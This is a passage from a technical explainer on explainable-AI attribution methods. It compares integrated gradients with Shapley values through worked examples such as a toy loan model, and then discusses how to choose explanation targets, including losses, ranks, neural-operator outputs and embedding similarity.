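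Even for multilinear targets, the match with Shapley values depends on using the straight-line path. Sun and Sundararajan prove that for such targets any path method whose features never reverse direction gives a weighted average over feature orders, and paths other than the straight line give unequal weights. In the loan model, the path (t, t², t) gave scores of (1, 2, 5), the same as an average that puts two-thirds of the weight on orders in which income comes before freedom from debt.

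### Formulas that are already multilinear

Many business formulas are multilinear, though neural networks rarely are. In an example from Sun and Sundararajan, a firm's spending on a foreign good is the amount it buys times the price times the exchange rate. The amount rises from 4 to 5, the price from 1 to 12 and the exchange rate from 1 to 1.5, so spending rises by 86. Multiplying each change by the derivative at the final values gives 18, 82.5 and 30, a total of 130.5. Integrated gradients and the Shapley value both give about 8.6, 62.3 and 15.1, which sum to 86.

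Even when the two methods agree, someone has to choose which variables the formula uses, and the scores depend on that choice. In another of Sun and Sundararajan's examples, an advertiser's cost per click doubles, from 1 to 2 dollars for search ads and from 1 to 2 cents for ads on other websites. Search ads get 100 clicks in both periods, while clicks on the website ads rise from 100 to 10,000. Spending rises from 101 to 400 dollars. If the formula treats the two kinds of ads separately, the higher costs per click account for 150.50 dollars of the increase. If it uses only total clicks and the overall cost per click, which fell from 50.5 to about 4 cents, the change in cost per click gets a score of about −2,397 dollars. The two methods agree exactly in both cases. Sun and Sundararajan recommend scoring the separate costs and then adding up the scores.

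### A squared feature breaks the equality

Integrated gradients and the Shapley value give different scores for the target x₁·x₂² at (1,1) with a reference of (0,0). The target's derivatives are x₂² and 2x₁x₂, which equal α² and 2α² at the point (α, α) on the straight line from the reference to the input. Their averages along the line are 1/3 and 2/3, so integrated gradients gives (1/3, 2/3). For the Shapley value, the target is 1 if both features are present and 0 otherwise, so the scores are (1/2, 1/2). If we add 0.1·x₁ to the target, the rankings differ too. Integrated gradients then gives about (0.43, 0.67), which ranks x₂ first, while the Shapley value gives (0.6, 0.5), which ranks x₁ first.

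The Aumann-Shapley value connects the two results by cutting features into thin slices. If we cut each feature into m equal slices and add up the Shapley values of x₁'s slices, the total for x₁·x₂² is (2m + 1)/(6m). This is 1/2 with one slice, 5/12 with two and 0.35 with ten, and it approaches 1/3 as the slices get thinner. For x₁·x₂, the total is 1/2 for every m. Sundararajan and Najmi describe the same process as random walks on a grid that stay closer to the diagonal as the grid gets finer.

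### Taylor interactions

*Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* explains the difference by expanding the target around the reference. A Taylor expansion writes a smooth function as a sum of terms, each a number times powers of the features' changes. With uᵢ = xᵉᵢ − xʳᵢ, a typical term is

I = c · u₁^κ₁ · u₂^κ₂ · … · u_d^κ_d.

The paper calls a term with only one feature an independent effect and a term with several features a Taylor interaction. Each attribution method is then a rule for dividing these terms among the features.

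Integrated gradients divides a term among its features in proportion to their exponents. If K is the sum of the exponents, the term grows as α^K along the line. Differentiating with respect to feature i brings down its exponent κᵢ, and integrating the remaining α^(K−1) gives 1/K, so feature i gets a share of κᵢ/K. The Shapley value divides the term equally among its features, because the term is zero unless all of them differ from the reference. For x₁·x₂², integrated gradients gives shares of 1/3 and 2/3, while the Shapley value gives 1/2 each.

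At (1,3), the four terms of the earlier example (x₁ + x₂)³ are x₁³ = 1, 3x₁²x₂ = 9, 3x₁x₂² = 27 and x₂³ = 27. Integrated gradients gives x₁ all of the first term, two-thirds of the second and one-third of the third, or 1 + 6 + 9 = 16. The Shapley value gives it all of the first term and half of each of the next two, or 1 + 4.5 + 13.5 = 19.

Adding up all the terms that involve exactly the same features gives the Harsanyi dividend of that group of features. Fumagalli and colleagues show that this sum is also the group's effect in a baseline version of functional ANOVA, a statistical technique that splits a function into parts for individual features and groups. The Shapley value depends only on these sums, but integrated gradients also depends on the exponents of the terms in each sum.

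The paper on Taylor interactions proposes three principles for a faithful attribution. A feature should get all of its independent effect, an interaction's effect should be divided only among the features in it, and those shares should add up to the whole effect. Shapley values and integrated gradients both satisfy all three, so the principles give no reason to choose one over the other. The paper also assigns the Shapley weights to Deep SHAP. That can't be true for a whole network, because Deep SHAP's scores for x₁·x₂·x₃ depend on the order of multiplication.

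The two methods agree whenever all the exponents within each interaction term of the expansion are equal. Multilinear targets meet this condition for any reference, because they stay multilinear when the reference moves and all their exponents are 1. The function x₁²·x₂² meets it with a reference of zero, and both methods give (1/2, 1/2) at (1,1). But the expansion starts from the reference, so moving the reference can change the exponents. With a reference of (1,0) and an explicand of (2,1), integrated gradients gives about (1.17, 2.83) for the same function, while the Shapley value gives (1.5, 2.5).

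The two methods can agree even when the exponents within a term are unequal, because their differences on separate terms can cancel. For the target x₁·x₂² + x₁²·x₂, both methods give (1, 1) at (1,1) with a reference of zero. At (1,2) the two terms have different values, so the differences no longer cancel, and integrated gradients gives (8/3, 10/3) while the Shapley value gives (3, 3).

These arguments require the target function to equal its Taylor expansion. ReLU networks have kinks, so they don't meet this requirement, and the paper suggests studying them through softplus, a smooth approximation to ReLU.

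### Agreement at every input

For two features, Sun and Sundararajan give an exact test that doesn't need a Taylor expansion. Draw a rectangle with the reference at its lower left corner and the explicand at its upper right, with x₁ on the horizontal axis. The straight line between them cuts the rectangle into two triangles. The mixed derivative ∂²γ/∂x₁∂x₂ measures how quickly the effect of one feature changes as the other grows. Let A be its integral over the triangle above the line and B its integral over the triangle below. Then feature 2's Shapley value minus its integrated-gradients score is

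(B − A) / 2.

For a model with two features, Shapley values and integrated gradients computed from the same baseline agree if the mixed derivative ∂²f/∂x₁∂x₂ has the same integral on both sides of the straight line from the baseline to the input, within the rectangle that has those two points as opposite corners. They disagree for f(x₁, x₂) = x₁·x₂² with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1). The mixed derivative is 2x₂, and its integral is 2/3 above the line, where x₂ > x₁, and 1/3 below it. The Shapley value for x₂ is 1/2, while integrated gradients gives it 2/3. The Shapley value is therefore lower by 1/6, which is half the difference between the two integrals.

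Sun and Sundararajan use this test to prove a converse. If the methods agree for every choice of reference and explicand, the target must be a multilinear function plus functions of single features. The proof applies A = B to a rectangle and to the two half-size rectangles along its diagonal. Subtracting the equations for the smaller rectangles from the equation for the whole leaves the upper-left and lower-right quarters, whose integrals must be equal. Since this holds for rectangles of every size and position, the mixed derivative must be constant. With more than two features, the proof takes each pair in turn and holds the rest fixed.

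A target outside this class can still give equal scores at particular inputs, because the converse concerns the target as a whole. Whether a target belongs to the class also depends on which number is being explained, so the loan model's log-odds z qualifies but its probability p does not.

### Equal corners, unequal scores

The targets x₁·x₂ and x₁·x₂² agree at all four corners of the square between (0,0) and (1,1). Adding a feature to any given subset therefore changes both targets by the same amount, so consistency requires each feature to have the same score for both. The Shapley value gives (1/2, 1/2) for both targets. Integrated gradients violates consistency because it gives (1/2, 1/2) for x₁·x₂ but (1/3, 2/3) for x₁·x₂².

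This is a serious objection when the features can only be on or off. The lender could replace the term 3·x₂·x₃ with 3·x₂·x₃² without changing any applicant's result, because x₃ is always 0 or 1. The Shapley values would stay at (1, 1.5, 5.5), but integrated gradients would give (1, 1, 6). Implementation invariance doesn't prevent this, because the two formulas differ at fractional inputs that no applicant can have.

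When features vary continuously, x₁·x₂ and x₁·x₂² are different models. At (0.5, 0.5), the first equals 0.25 and the second 0.125, but baseline Shapley does not account for this difference. Sundararajan and Najmi state a version of consistency in terms of derivatives. If a feature's derivative is non-negative in one model and at least as large everywhere in another, its score must be at least as large in the second model. Both methods satisfy this because both average derivatives along paths. Between the corners, the derivative for x₁ is smaller in x₁·x₂² than in x₁·x₂, so there is a reason for integrated gradients to give x₁ less credit in x₁·x₂².

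However, the reply depends on each feature having a meaningful scale. The volume of a cylinder is proportional to its height times the square of its radius. With a reference of zero, integrated gradients gives the radius two-thirds of the credit. If the formula uses the area of the base instead of the radius, height and area get half each. The Shapley value splits the credit equally in both versions. Sun and Sundararajan note that the Shapley value is unaffected by any change of scale that preserves the order of a feature's values, whereas integrated gradients is unaffected only by changes like the one from Celsius to Fahrenheit. Someone who uses the two-thirds figure therefore needs a reason to describe the cylinder by its radius rather than its base area.

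The methods also run the model on different inputs. With a black reference image, integrated gradients uses darker versions of the photograph, while baseline Shapley uses mixtures of black and original pixels. Sundararajan and Najmi consider the mixtures less realistic.

### Demand monotonicity against proportionality

Sundararajan and Najmi trace the disagreement to two axioms, demand monotonicity for baseline Shapley and proportionality for integrated gradients. Both axioms come from the theory of cost sharing, where the reference is zero and increasing a demand never lowers the cost. To apply the results to models, they shift and reverse the features so that the reference is zero and no explicand value is negative. They then add a linear function steep enough to make the target increase with every feature. Because both methods are linear, subtracting the added function's scores gives the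 scores for the original target.

Integrated gradients can violate demand monotonicity, which requires that a feature's score not fall as the feature increases if increasing it never lowers the output. For min(x₁, x₂) with a reference of zero, integrated gradients gives all the credit to the smaller feature, because the function equals that feature along the whole line from the reference to the input. At (0.9, 1), x₁ scores 0.9. If x₁ rises to 5, its score falls to 0, whereas its Shapley value rises from 0.45 to 0.5.

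Sundararajan and Najmi use the same function at (5,1) but report baseline Shapley scores of 2.5 and −1.5, which don't follow from their definition. Neither feature alone can raise the minimum above zero, so the correct scores are 0.5 each. Their interpretation of the negative score, that x₂ acts to decrease the minimum, therefore doesn't hold.

The Shapley value instead violates proportionality, as we saw with (x₁ + x₂)³. Sundararajan and Najmi find the proportional scores for that function a bit more principled, but they don't say either method is better overall.

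The two axioms never conflict on targets where the methods always agree. For example, (x₁ + x₂)² equals x₁² + x₂² + 2x₁x₂, a multilinear term plus functions of single features. Both methods give x₁ its proportional share, x₁² + x₁x₂.

### Shapley values from estimated gradients

With the multilinear extension, a gradient method can also compute Shapley values for a model that isn't multilinear or even differentiable. The path must run through the probabilities that features are present instead of through the feature values. The extension is always smooth in those probabilities, even if the model is a decision tree.

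Two methods for models that users can only query, without access to exact gradients, show the difference. *On Gradient-like Explanation under a Black-box Setting* (2023) introduced GEEX, which follows the straight line from the reference to the explicand, as integrated gradients does, but estimates the gradients. Its scores satisfy completeness only approximately, because the estimated gradients and the numerical integral both introduce errors. *GEFA* (Cai, Ardoin and Wunder, 2025) moves the calculation to a proxy space so that the method can handle any type of input. It also estimates gradients along a path, but its scores are unbiased estimates of the Shapley values, meaning that they are correct on average.

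A simple estimator shows how this can work. Choose t at random between 0 and 1, then switch each feature on with probability t. Let Zᵢ be 1 if feature i is on and 0 otherwise, and run the model once to get v(Z). The quantity

v(Z) · (Zᵢ − t) / (t(1 − t))

has an average equal to the derivative of M with respect to tᵢ. Averaging over t as well gives the Shapley value. For the loan model at t = 1/2, all eight subsets are equally likely, and the multiplier is 2 if the feature is on and −2 if it is off. The four values with income sum to 24 and the four without it sum to 2, so the estimate for income averages 2·(24 − 2)/8 = 5.5. The same eight runs also give 1 and 1.5 for the other features. One value of t is enough here only because no interaction involves more than two features.

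Each run contributes to every feature's score, whereas a marginal contribution uses the difference between two runs to score only one feature. Cai and colleagues argue that marginal contributions can therefore waste information, and in several settings they report better explanations than traditional sampling methods produce. The simple estimator divides by numbers close to zero when t is near 0 or 1, so a practical version must control the resulting noise.

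For x₁·x₂² at (1,1), a path over feature presence gives (1/2, 1/2), because M is t₁·t₂, as it is for x₁·x₂. The straight line through the feature values gives (1/3, 2/3). Other ways of combining subsets and gradient paths can lose completeness. *GRALIS* (Fanale, 2026) proves that one such combination attributes only 1/d of the value of an interaction among d features.

### Conditions for exact agreement

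Except in the last two rows, the table compares ordinary integrated gradients with baseline Shapley values for the same reference.

| Condition | Do the scores match? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Only one feature differs from the reference | Always | That feature gets the whole difference |
| The target is a sum of functions of single features | Always | x₁² + log x₂ |
| The target is multilinear, with or without added functions of single features | Always | Loan model: (1, 1.5, 5.5) |
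| Exponents are equal within every interaction term around the reference | Yes, for that reference | x₁²·x₂² at (1,1), reference (0,0): (1/2, 1/2) |
| Exponents are unequal, but the differences cancel | Yes, for that reference and explicand | x₁·x₂² + x₁²·x₂ at (1,1), reference (0,0): (1, 1) |
| Exponents are unequal, and the differences don't cancel | No | x₁·x₂² at (1,1), reference (0,0): (1/3, 2/3) and (1/2, 1/2) |
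| The gradient path runs over feature presence | Always, for any target | x₁·x₂² at (1,1), reference (0,0): (1/2, 1/2) |
| Expected gradients against conditional Shapley values | Not in general, even for a linear target | Model x₁ with x₂ a duplicate, at (1,1): (1, 0) and (1/2, 1/2) |

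## What can be chosen as the explanation target?

The lender in the loan example may want to understand something other than the log-odds, such as why it approved an applicant, why a prediction turned out wrong, or which features its model needs to be accurate. Answering each question means explaining a different number. Attribution methods can explain any number that meets a few technical requirements, which are weaker for removal-based methods than for gradient-based ones.

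### What a method needs from the target

A removal-based method needs a target that returns one finite number for every altered input the method tries. Covert and colleagues note that almost any function qualifies, including a network's hidden layer or a function from outside machine learning that can handle missing inputs. The target may also use fixed information besides the input, such as the explicand's true label or the scores of other applicants.

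Some measures of error can be infinite. Log loss, for example, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual outcome. If the model gives that outcome a probability of zero for even one altered input, the loss is infinite and the scores are meaningless.

Integrated gradients needs a target that has no jumps along the path and has a derivative at almost every point on it. Many targets that people care about jump, including the predicted label, an applicant's rank and the decision to approve a loan.

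### A yes-or-no decision

Suppose the lender approves a loan when z, the log-odds, exceeds 6, and the target is 1 for approval and 0 for refusal. Of the eight combinations of features, only {2,3} and {1,2,3} lead to approval, with log-odds of 7 and 8. Approval requires both income and freedom from debt, and the applicant's history with the bank never changes the decision. The Shapley values are therefore (0, 1/2, 1/2).

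Integrated gradients gives (0, 0, 0). Along the line from (0,0,0) to (1,1,1), the log-odds pass 6 about 81% of the way to the explicand. The target is flat before and after that point, so every gradient the method calculates is zero. The scores sum to 0 although the target rose by 1, and comparing these two numbers reveals the failure.

One fix is to replace the jump with a steep but smooth rise. As the rise gets steeper, the integrated-gradients scores approach (0.10, 0.25, 0.65). These are proportional to the derivatives of z (about 1, 2.4 and 6.4) at the point on the line where z crosses 6. The scores now sum to 1, but they still differ from the Shapley values. The applicant's history gets credit because it would help someone with 81% of each advantage cross the threshold, although no such applicant exists. In practice, a steep rise can also easily fall between two of the points where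 the software calculates gradients, and then the scores are again close to zero.

The cutoff is part of the target. If the lender lowers it to 4.5, an applicant with a steady income and a long history qualifies even with debt, and the Shapley values become (1/6, 1/6, 2/3).

### The axioms apply to the target

The axioms in the earlier sections apply to whatever function a method explains, and the proofs don't require that function to be a class probability. Lin and colleagues point out that if a method satisfies completeness, its scores for a similarity target add up to the change in similarity.

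The other axioms also hold, but they apply to the target rather than the model behind it. The applicant's history is a dummy feature for the approval decision, even though the model uses it and it always raises the log-odds. Income and freedom from debt are interchangeable for the decision, so they get equal scores, but they are not interchangeable for the log-odds.

Linearity is especially useful when a target combines several numbers. If γ = a·γ₁ + b·γ₂, then

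φᵢ(γ) = a·φᵢ(γ₁) + b·φᵢ(γ₂).

Suppose the lender also predicts how much other business an applicant will bring, w = 2·x₁·x₂, and rates applicants by z + 3w. The scores for z are (1, 1.5, 5.5) and those for w are (1, 1, 0), so the scores for the rating are (4, 4.5, 5.5). They sum to 14, the full applicant's rating. Combining scores this way requires the same reference and removal rule for both targets, so it fails when the choice of reference depends on the target, as in Hentschel's method.

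No such rule exists for nonlinear combinations. The additive model x₁ + 1.5·x₂ + 5.5·x₃ has the same log-odds scores as the loan model, (1, 1.5, 5.5). But with a cutoff of 6, the additive model approves applicants with only features 1 and 3, whose log-odds are 6.5, and the Shapley values for its decision are (1/6, 1/6, 2/3), compared with (0, 1/2, 1/2) for the loan model. The log-odds scores therefore don't determine the decision scores, so explaining the decision requires running the method again on that target.

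### Predictions and losses

The table lists the main targets of removal-based methods, which Covert and colleagues call "model behavior". In the table, F(x_S) is the model's output when only the features in S are present, and its value depends on the removal rule. The loss is ℓ, the true label is y, and capital letters stand for random draws from the data.

| Target | Value of subset S | Question | Methods |
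|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | F(x_S) | Why is this output high or low? | SHAP, LIME, occlusion |
| Loss on one example | −ℓ(F(x_S), y) | Which features made this prediction more or less correct? | LossSHAP, CXPlain |
| Expected loss on one example | −E[ℓ(F(x_S), Y)], with Y drawn given x | Which features predict what could have happened? | INVASE |
| Loss over a dataset | −E[ℓ(F(X_S), Y)] | Which features does the model's accuracy depend on? | SAGE, permutation tests |
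| Distance from the full output | −ℓ(F(x_S), F(x)) | Which features are enough to reproduce this output? | L2X, REAL-X |
| Distance from the full output over a dataset | −E[ℓ(F(X_S), F(X))] | Which features account for the variation in outputs? | Shapley Effects |

Most methods explain a prediction. This is true of 16 of the 29 entries in Covert and colleagues' list, which counts some variants separately. Users can first convert the prediction to another scale, such as log-odds. The minus signs in the table make the value rise when a feature improves the prediction.

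LossSHAP applies the Shapley value to the loss on one example. For the loan model with log loss and the all-zero applicant as the reference, the loss falls from 0.693 at the reference to almost zero for the full applicant, if that applicant repays. The Shapley values of minus the loss are (0.192, 0.005, 0.496). Freedom from debt gets just 0.005 because it helps only applicants with a steady income, whose loss is already small.

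If the same applicant defaults, the model was confidently wrong. The log loss for a default equals the log loss for repayment plus z, so the new scores follow by linearity. Subtracting the scores for z, (1, 1.5, 5.5), from the scores for repayment gives about (−0.81, −1.50, −5.00). All three features made the prediction worse by raising the predicted chance of repayment. Scores for the prediction would be the same in both cases because they don't use the label, so a developer looking for the source of a model's mistakes learns more from explaining the loss.

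### Targets for a whole dataset

SAGE explains the expected loss over the dataset. Since this is an average of losses on single examples, linearity implies that SAGE scores are averages of LossSHAP scores. Gradient-based methods can produce global scores in the same way, by explaining the loss on each example and averaging the results.

Fumagalli and colleagues compare this target, which they call the risk game, with a sensitivity game whose value is the variance of F(X_S). The two games can differ on whether a feature is useful. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are independent and each is 1 or −1 with equal probability. The true label is x₁, but the model has also fitted noise and returns x₁ + x₂.

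| Features present | Variance of the output | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 1 |
| {1} | 1 | 0 |
| {2} | 1 | 2 |
| {1,2} | 2 | 1 |
| Shapley values | (1, 1) | (1, −1), for minus the error |

The features contribute equally to the variation in the model's output, but feature 1 improves the predictions as much as feature 2 worsens them. The scores for the error sum to zero because the model is no more accurate than a constant prediction of 0.

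Fumagalli and colleagues prove that, when features are independent, each Harsanyi dividend of the variance is the variance of the part of the model that depends jointly on the corresponding group of features. If half of all loan applicants have each advantage, independently of the others, the log-odds have a variance of 8.94. The dividends are 7.5625 for income, 0.5625 for freedom from debt, 0.25 for the third feature, and 0.5625 for the pair of income and freedom from debt. Dividing the pair's share equally gives Shapley values of about 7.84, 0.84 and 0.25, so income accounts for 88% of the variance across applicants. If the features are correlated, the dividends also include covariances and can't be interpreted this way.

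The table lists Shapley Effects as a distance from the full output, but with squared-error loss and conditional removal, it gives the same scores as the variance of F(X_S). The variance of the full output is then the variance of F(X_S) plus the average squared distance between F(X_S) and the full output. The two value functions therefore differ only by a constant, which cancels when we calculate the change in value from adding a feature.

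### Averaging before or after the loss

Marginal and conditional removal replace absent features with many different values and average the results. If the target is a loss, one can average the predictions and then calculate the loss, or calculate a loss for each prediction and then average the losses. Covert and colleagues average the predictions first. Pliatsika's general definition allows any "profit function" of the model's output and applies that function before averaging. If γ is a loss, the earlier formula for marginal removal also calculates the losses before averaging.

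The order can change the sign of a score. Suppose a model predicts $300,000 for a house with a garden and $100,000 for one without, and half of all houses have a garden. One house with a garden sells for $230,000. We want the garden's score for the squared error on this house, with prices in thousands of dollars.

- **Averaging predictions first:** without information about the garden, the average prediction is 200, and its squared error is 30² = 900. With the garden, the prediction is 300 and the error is 70² = 4,900. The garden scores −4,000.
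- **Averaging losses:** without information about the garden, the two predictions have squared errors of 130² = 16,900 and 70² = 4,900, which average 10,900. With the garden, the error is 4,900. The garden scores +6,000.

The two scores differ by 10,000, which is the variance of the two predictions. With squared error, averaging losses rather than predictions always adds the variance due to the absent features. Both calculations are valid, but the first compares the model with someone who doesn't know about the garden and predicts the average, while the second compares it with a model that receives the garden status of a random house.

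Averaging predictions before calculating the loss suits questions about how much information a feature provides. Ordinary software for expected gradients averages losses instead when a user sets the loss as the target, because the method averages gradients of the loss over references. An ordinary permutation test also calculates the loss on each shuffled input, so its results can differ from those of the formula under which Covert and colleagues list it. With a single reference, there is nothing to average, so the order makes no difference.

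### Uncertainty

A doctor might accept a model's diagnosis but want to know which findings made the model sure of it. Entropy is a common measure of uncertainty. For a yes-or-no outcome with probability p, it is

H = −p·log₂ p − (1 − p)·log₂(1 − p).

The explanation target can be the entropy of a binary classifier's prediction, which is 1 bit when the predicted probability p is 1/2 and 0 when p is 0 or 1. David Watson and colleagues have developed Shapley values for entropy-based targets.

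The reference applicant in the loan model has even odds, so the entropy starts at 1 bit. It falls to about 0.004 bits for the full applicant, and the Shapley values are (−0.094, −0.038, −0.864). A negative score means that the feature made the prediction more certain. The scores don't show the direction of the prediction. A feature that moved the log-odds from 0 to 1 would reduce the entropy by 0.16 bits, and so would one that moved them from 0 to −1.

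The order of averaging matters for entropy too. For example, a model might predict a probability of 1 after a positive test result and 0 after a negative one, with the two results equally common. If we average the predictions first, the probability without the test is 1/2 and the entropy is 1 bit, so the test removes all the uncertainty. Each individual prediction has zero entropy, so averaging the entropies instead gives zero with or without the test, and the test gets no credit.

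### Ranks and grades

An employer who interviews the top ten applicants acts on their ranks, so an applicant's score matters only relative to the others' scores. Pliatsika describes how to make the rank the explanation target by treating the other applicants' scores as fixed.

Suppose three other loan applicants have log-odds of 4.5, 6 and 7.5, and the target is the number of them our applicant outranks. This number rises from 0 at the reference to 3 at the explicand. It is the sum of three yes-or-no targets, one for each competitor, so by linearity each feature's Shapley value is the sum of its Shapley values for those three targets.

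| Competitor's log-odds | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 |
| 6 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 7.5 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Places gained | 1/2 | 1 | 3/2 |

The three features share the credit equally for beating the strongest competitor, because the applicant needs all three to do it. The scores would change if the competitors changed, even with the same model and applicant. Integrated gradients returns zeros for this target, because each term in the sum is flat except for a jump.

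A similar target can explain why a particular result did or didn't occur. Pliatsika considers a student who received a B+ and wants to know why it wasn't an A−. The target is 1 if the model assigns an A− and 0 otherwise. It is 0 for this student, so if a tenth of the students in the reference population get an A−, the scores sum to −0.1. A strongly negative score marks a feature that kept the student out of the A− band. This target is 0 for an A as well as for a C. To explain why the student didn't do better in general, the target should be 1 for an A− or higher.

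Pliatsika also distinguishes this target from using A− students as the reference, which supplies the values that replace the student's own. The target determines whether the resulting combination counts as a success.

### Outputs that are functions

Some models output a whole function. A neural operator, for example, might take the temperature at every point along a metal rod and predict the temperature at every point a minute later. Engineers use such models as fast substitutes for solving physical equations. *OperatorSHAP* (Stiller, Czaja and colleagues, 2026) explains these models by first reducing the output to one number, usually its value at a chosen point. The paper shows that any differentiable summary of the output, such as its average over a region, would also work. When the output is a flow of air or water, which has a direction, the paper uses its speed.

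The input is a function as well, so it has no fixed list of features. One could score the points of a measurement grid, but halving the spacing on a rod would double the number of players and change every score. Stiller and colleagues instead give scores to regions of the input, using the Aumann-Shapley value, which allows infinitely many players. Let u₀ be the actual input, ū the reference function and h = u₀ − ū. A smooth mask η is near 1 inside a region and near 0 outside it. Writing γ for the output at the chosen point, the region's score is

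φ(η) = ∫₀¹ Dγ(ū + t·h)[η·h] dt.

Dγ(…)[η·h] is the rate at which γ changes when the input moves towards u₀ only inside the region. The formula is integrated gradients with regions in place of features. If the masks add up to 1 everywhere, the scores add up to γ(u₀) − γ(ū), for the same reason as before. Stiller and colleagues prove that the formula applies to a standard type of neural operator if its activation functions are smooth, and in their tests it also worked well with ReLUs.

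Two simple equations show what such scores look like. When heat spreads through a rod, the credit for the temperature at a point is concentrated around that point and scaled by the initial temperature. When a steady current carries a substance, all the credit for the amount at a point belongs to the place upstream where that substance started. OperatorSHAP, a neural network that Stiller and colleagues trained to produce such scores, correctly assigned credit to the upstream place. However, its highest score was at the point being explained, because the model has connections that pass the input at a point directly to the output there. A physicist could easily mistake that score for a property of the current, when it is due to a fault in the model.

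Stiller and colleagues also tested a yes-or-no target, which is 1 if the output at the chosen point is closer to its value for the actual input than to its value for the reference, and 0 otherwise. They compared each method with Shapley values estimated from many more model runs. One test used Burgers' equation, a simple model of fluid flow, with 64 regions. When the target was the output itself, integrated gradients had a median correlation of 0.999 with the estimated Shapley values. For the yes-or-no target it returned only zeros, so the correlation was undefined. On that target, KernelSHAP, which doesn't need gradients, had a correlation of 0.855, and OperatorSHAP had 0.990. The failure in the three-feature loan model therefore also occurs in models of realistic size. It depends on the target, since the underlying model was the same in both tests.

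### Fast algorithms restrict the target

A method that only needs to run the model, such as KernelSHAP, works with any target that removal-based methods can handle. Faster algorithms often rely on the model's structure, which a new target may not preserve.

TreeSHAP calculates Shapley values for decision trees without running the model on every subset of features. Large tree models add up the outputs of many trees, so by linearity TreeSHAP can explain each tree separately and add the scores. The loan model, for example, is a sum of two small trees. One returns 1 if the applicant has a long history with the bank and 0 otherwise. The other returns 0 without a steady income, 4 with a steady income but other debts, and 7 with a steady income and no other debts. Their scores are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1.5, 5.5), which add up to the scores for z.

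This shortcut doesn't work for the approval decision, because the decision depends on whether the sum exceeds 6 and can't be divided into one decision per tree. It also fails for a log loss or any other nonlinear function of the sum. One common version of TreeSHAP has its own removal rule. When it reaches a split on an absent feature, it follows both branches and weights them by how many training examples took each. Covert and colleagues describe this as a rough approximation to conditional removal.

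Hugh Chen, Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee extended Deep SHAP to a series of models in which each uses the previous one's output. The last step can be a loss, so the method can explain a tree model's loss by starting from scores for the model's output. With a single reference, it multiplies those scores by the ratio of the change in the loss to the change in the output.

For the loan applicant who repays, minus the log loss rises by 0.693 as the log-odds rise by 8, so the multiplier is about 0.087. The method gives (0.087, 0.130, 0.476), whereas the exact Shapley values are (0.192, 0.005, 0.496). Both sets of scores have the right sum, but the method overstates the role of freedom from debt because it uses one average slope for a loss that is steep near the reference and almost flat near the explicand. The method is less accurate for the approval decision, where it gives (0.125, 0.188, 0.688)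 instead of (0, 1/2, 1/2). The applicant's history gets a score of 0.125 even though it never changes the decision.

A trained explainer like OperatorSHAP restricts the target in a different way. It returns all the scores in a single pass, but Stiller and colleagues had to train a separate explainer for each combination of physical equation and type of target. In their tests, training saved computation overall only after 11,000 to 370,000 explanations, depending on the equation and the method it replaced. A user who switches from the output to a yes-or-no target has to train another explainer.

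## How are embeddings, generated text and internal components explained?

The targets so far start from numbers with a known meaning, such as a probability, a price or a temperature. Many networks don't return such numbers. An image encoder turns a photograph into an embedding, a list of numbers that other programs use to compare, group or classify images. A language model returns text. Before any method can be applied to these outputs, someone has to define a number to explain. The same methods can also be used inside a network, where a neuron can be either the target or one of the players.

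### Similarity to the explicand's own embedding

An embedding may have hundreds of coordinates, and nobody chose what any of them should mean, so explaining a single coordinate is rarely useful. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Label-Free Explainability for Unsupervised Models*, explain all of them together. Let f₁ to f_m be the coordinates. One could score the features separately for each coordinate and add up the results, weighting coordinate j by fⱼ(xᵉ), its value at the explicand. Neurons that are inactive at the explicand then count for nothing. If the attribution method satisfies linearity, the weighted sum of the scores is also the score for a single target:

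Σⱼ fⱼ(xᵉ)·φᵢ(fⱼ) = φᵢ(γ), with γ(x) = Σⱼ fⱼ(xᵉ)·fⱼ(x).

This target is the dot product of the explicand's embedding with the embedding of x. The method needs to run only once instead of m times. Crabbé and van der Schaar call the scores label-free because no class label is needed to select an output.

Suppose an encoder turns a loan applicant's features into the two numbers (x₁, 4·x₃ + 3·x₂·x₃), and the explicand's embedding is (1, 7). The features' scores are (1, 0, 0) for the first coordinate and (0, 1.5, 5.5) for the second. Weighting these by 1 and 7 and adding them gives (1, 10.5, 38.5). The total is 50, the squared length of the embedding, because the target is zero at the reference. Feature 1 gets 1/50 of the credit here, compared with 1/8 for the log-odds z, which is the unweighted sum of the same two coordinates. Its share is smaller here because coordinates with larger values get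 larger weights.

Rotating all the embeddings together changes their coordinates but not their dot products, so attribution scores for the dot product stay the same. This is an advantage over explaining any single coordinate.

### Cosine similarity and random masks

In *RELAX*, Wickstrøm, Trosten and colleagues (2021) use cosine similarity, which is the dot product divided by the product of the two embeddings' lengths. They argue that an embedding's direction carries the essential meaning, and note that many encoders are trained with cosine similarity. The two targets can give different results. If masking part of an image changes its embedding from (3, 4) to (1.5, 2), the dot product with the original falls from 25 to 12.5, but the cosine stays at 1.

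The cosine reaches its maximum of 1 at the explicand, where the embedding is compared with itself. A smooth function has zero derivatives at a maximum, so the plain gradient and gradient-times-input give every feature a score of zero. Integrated gradients still works because its path starts away from the explicand. The cosine is undefined for an embedding of all zeros, such as the reference applicant's in the loan example.

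RELAX doesn't use gradients. It masks random parts of the image and calculates s, the cosine similarity between the masked and original embeddings. The score of pixel i is

Rᵢ = E[s·Mᵢ],

where Mᵢ is 1 if the mask keeps the pixel and 0 if it hides it. If each mask keeps every pixel independently with probability p, Rᵢ equals p times the average similarity among the masks that keep pixel i. A pixel that the encoder ignores therefore scores p times the overall average similarity, not zero, and the scores don't satisfy completeness. Their ranking is still meaningful, since it matches the ranking by how much keeping each pixel raises the similarity on average. In practice RELAX enlarges small random grids into smooth masks, so neighbouring pixels appear and disappear together and this match is only approximate.

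Wickstrøm and colleagues use 3,000 masks and say that this keeps the error of a score below 0.01 with 99% probability. But their formula gives an error of about 0.03 for 3,000 masks and requires about 26,500 masks for an error of 0.01.

They also report an uncertainty for each pixel, based on how much the similarity varies from mask to mask. Using more masks makes the scores more precise but doesn't reduce this variation. *REPEAT* (2024) objects that this uncertainty measures how much the importance scores vary, not how certain one can be that a pixel matters.

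### Corpus and foil

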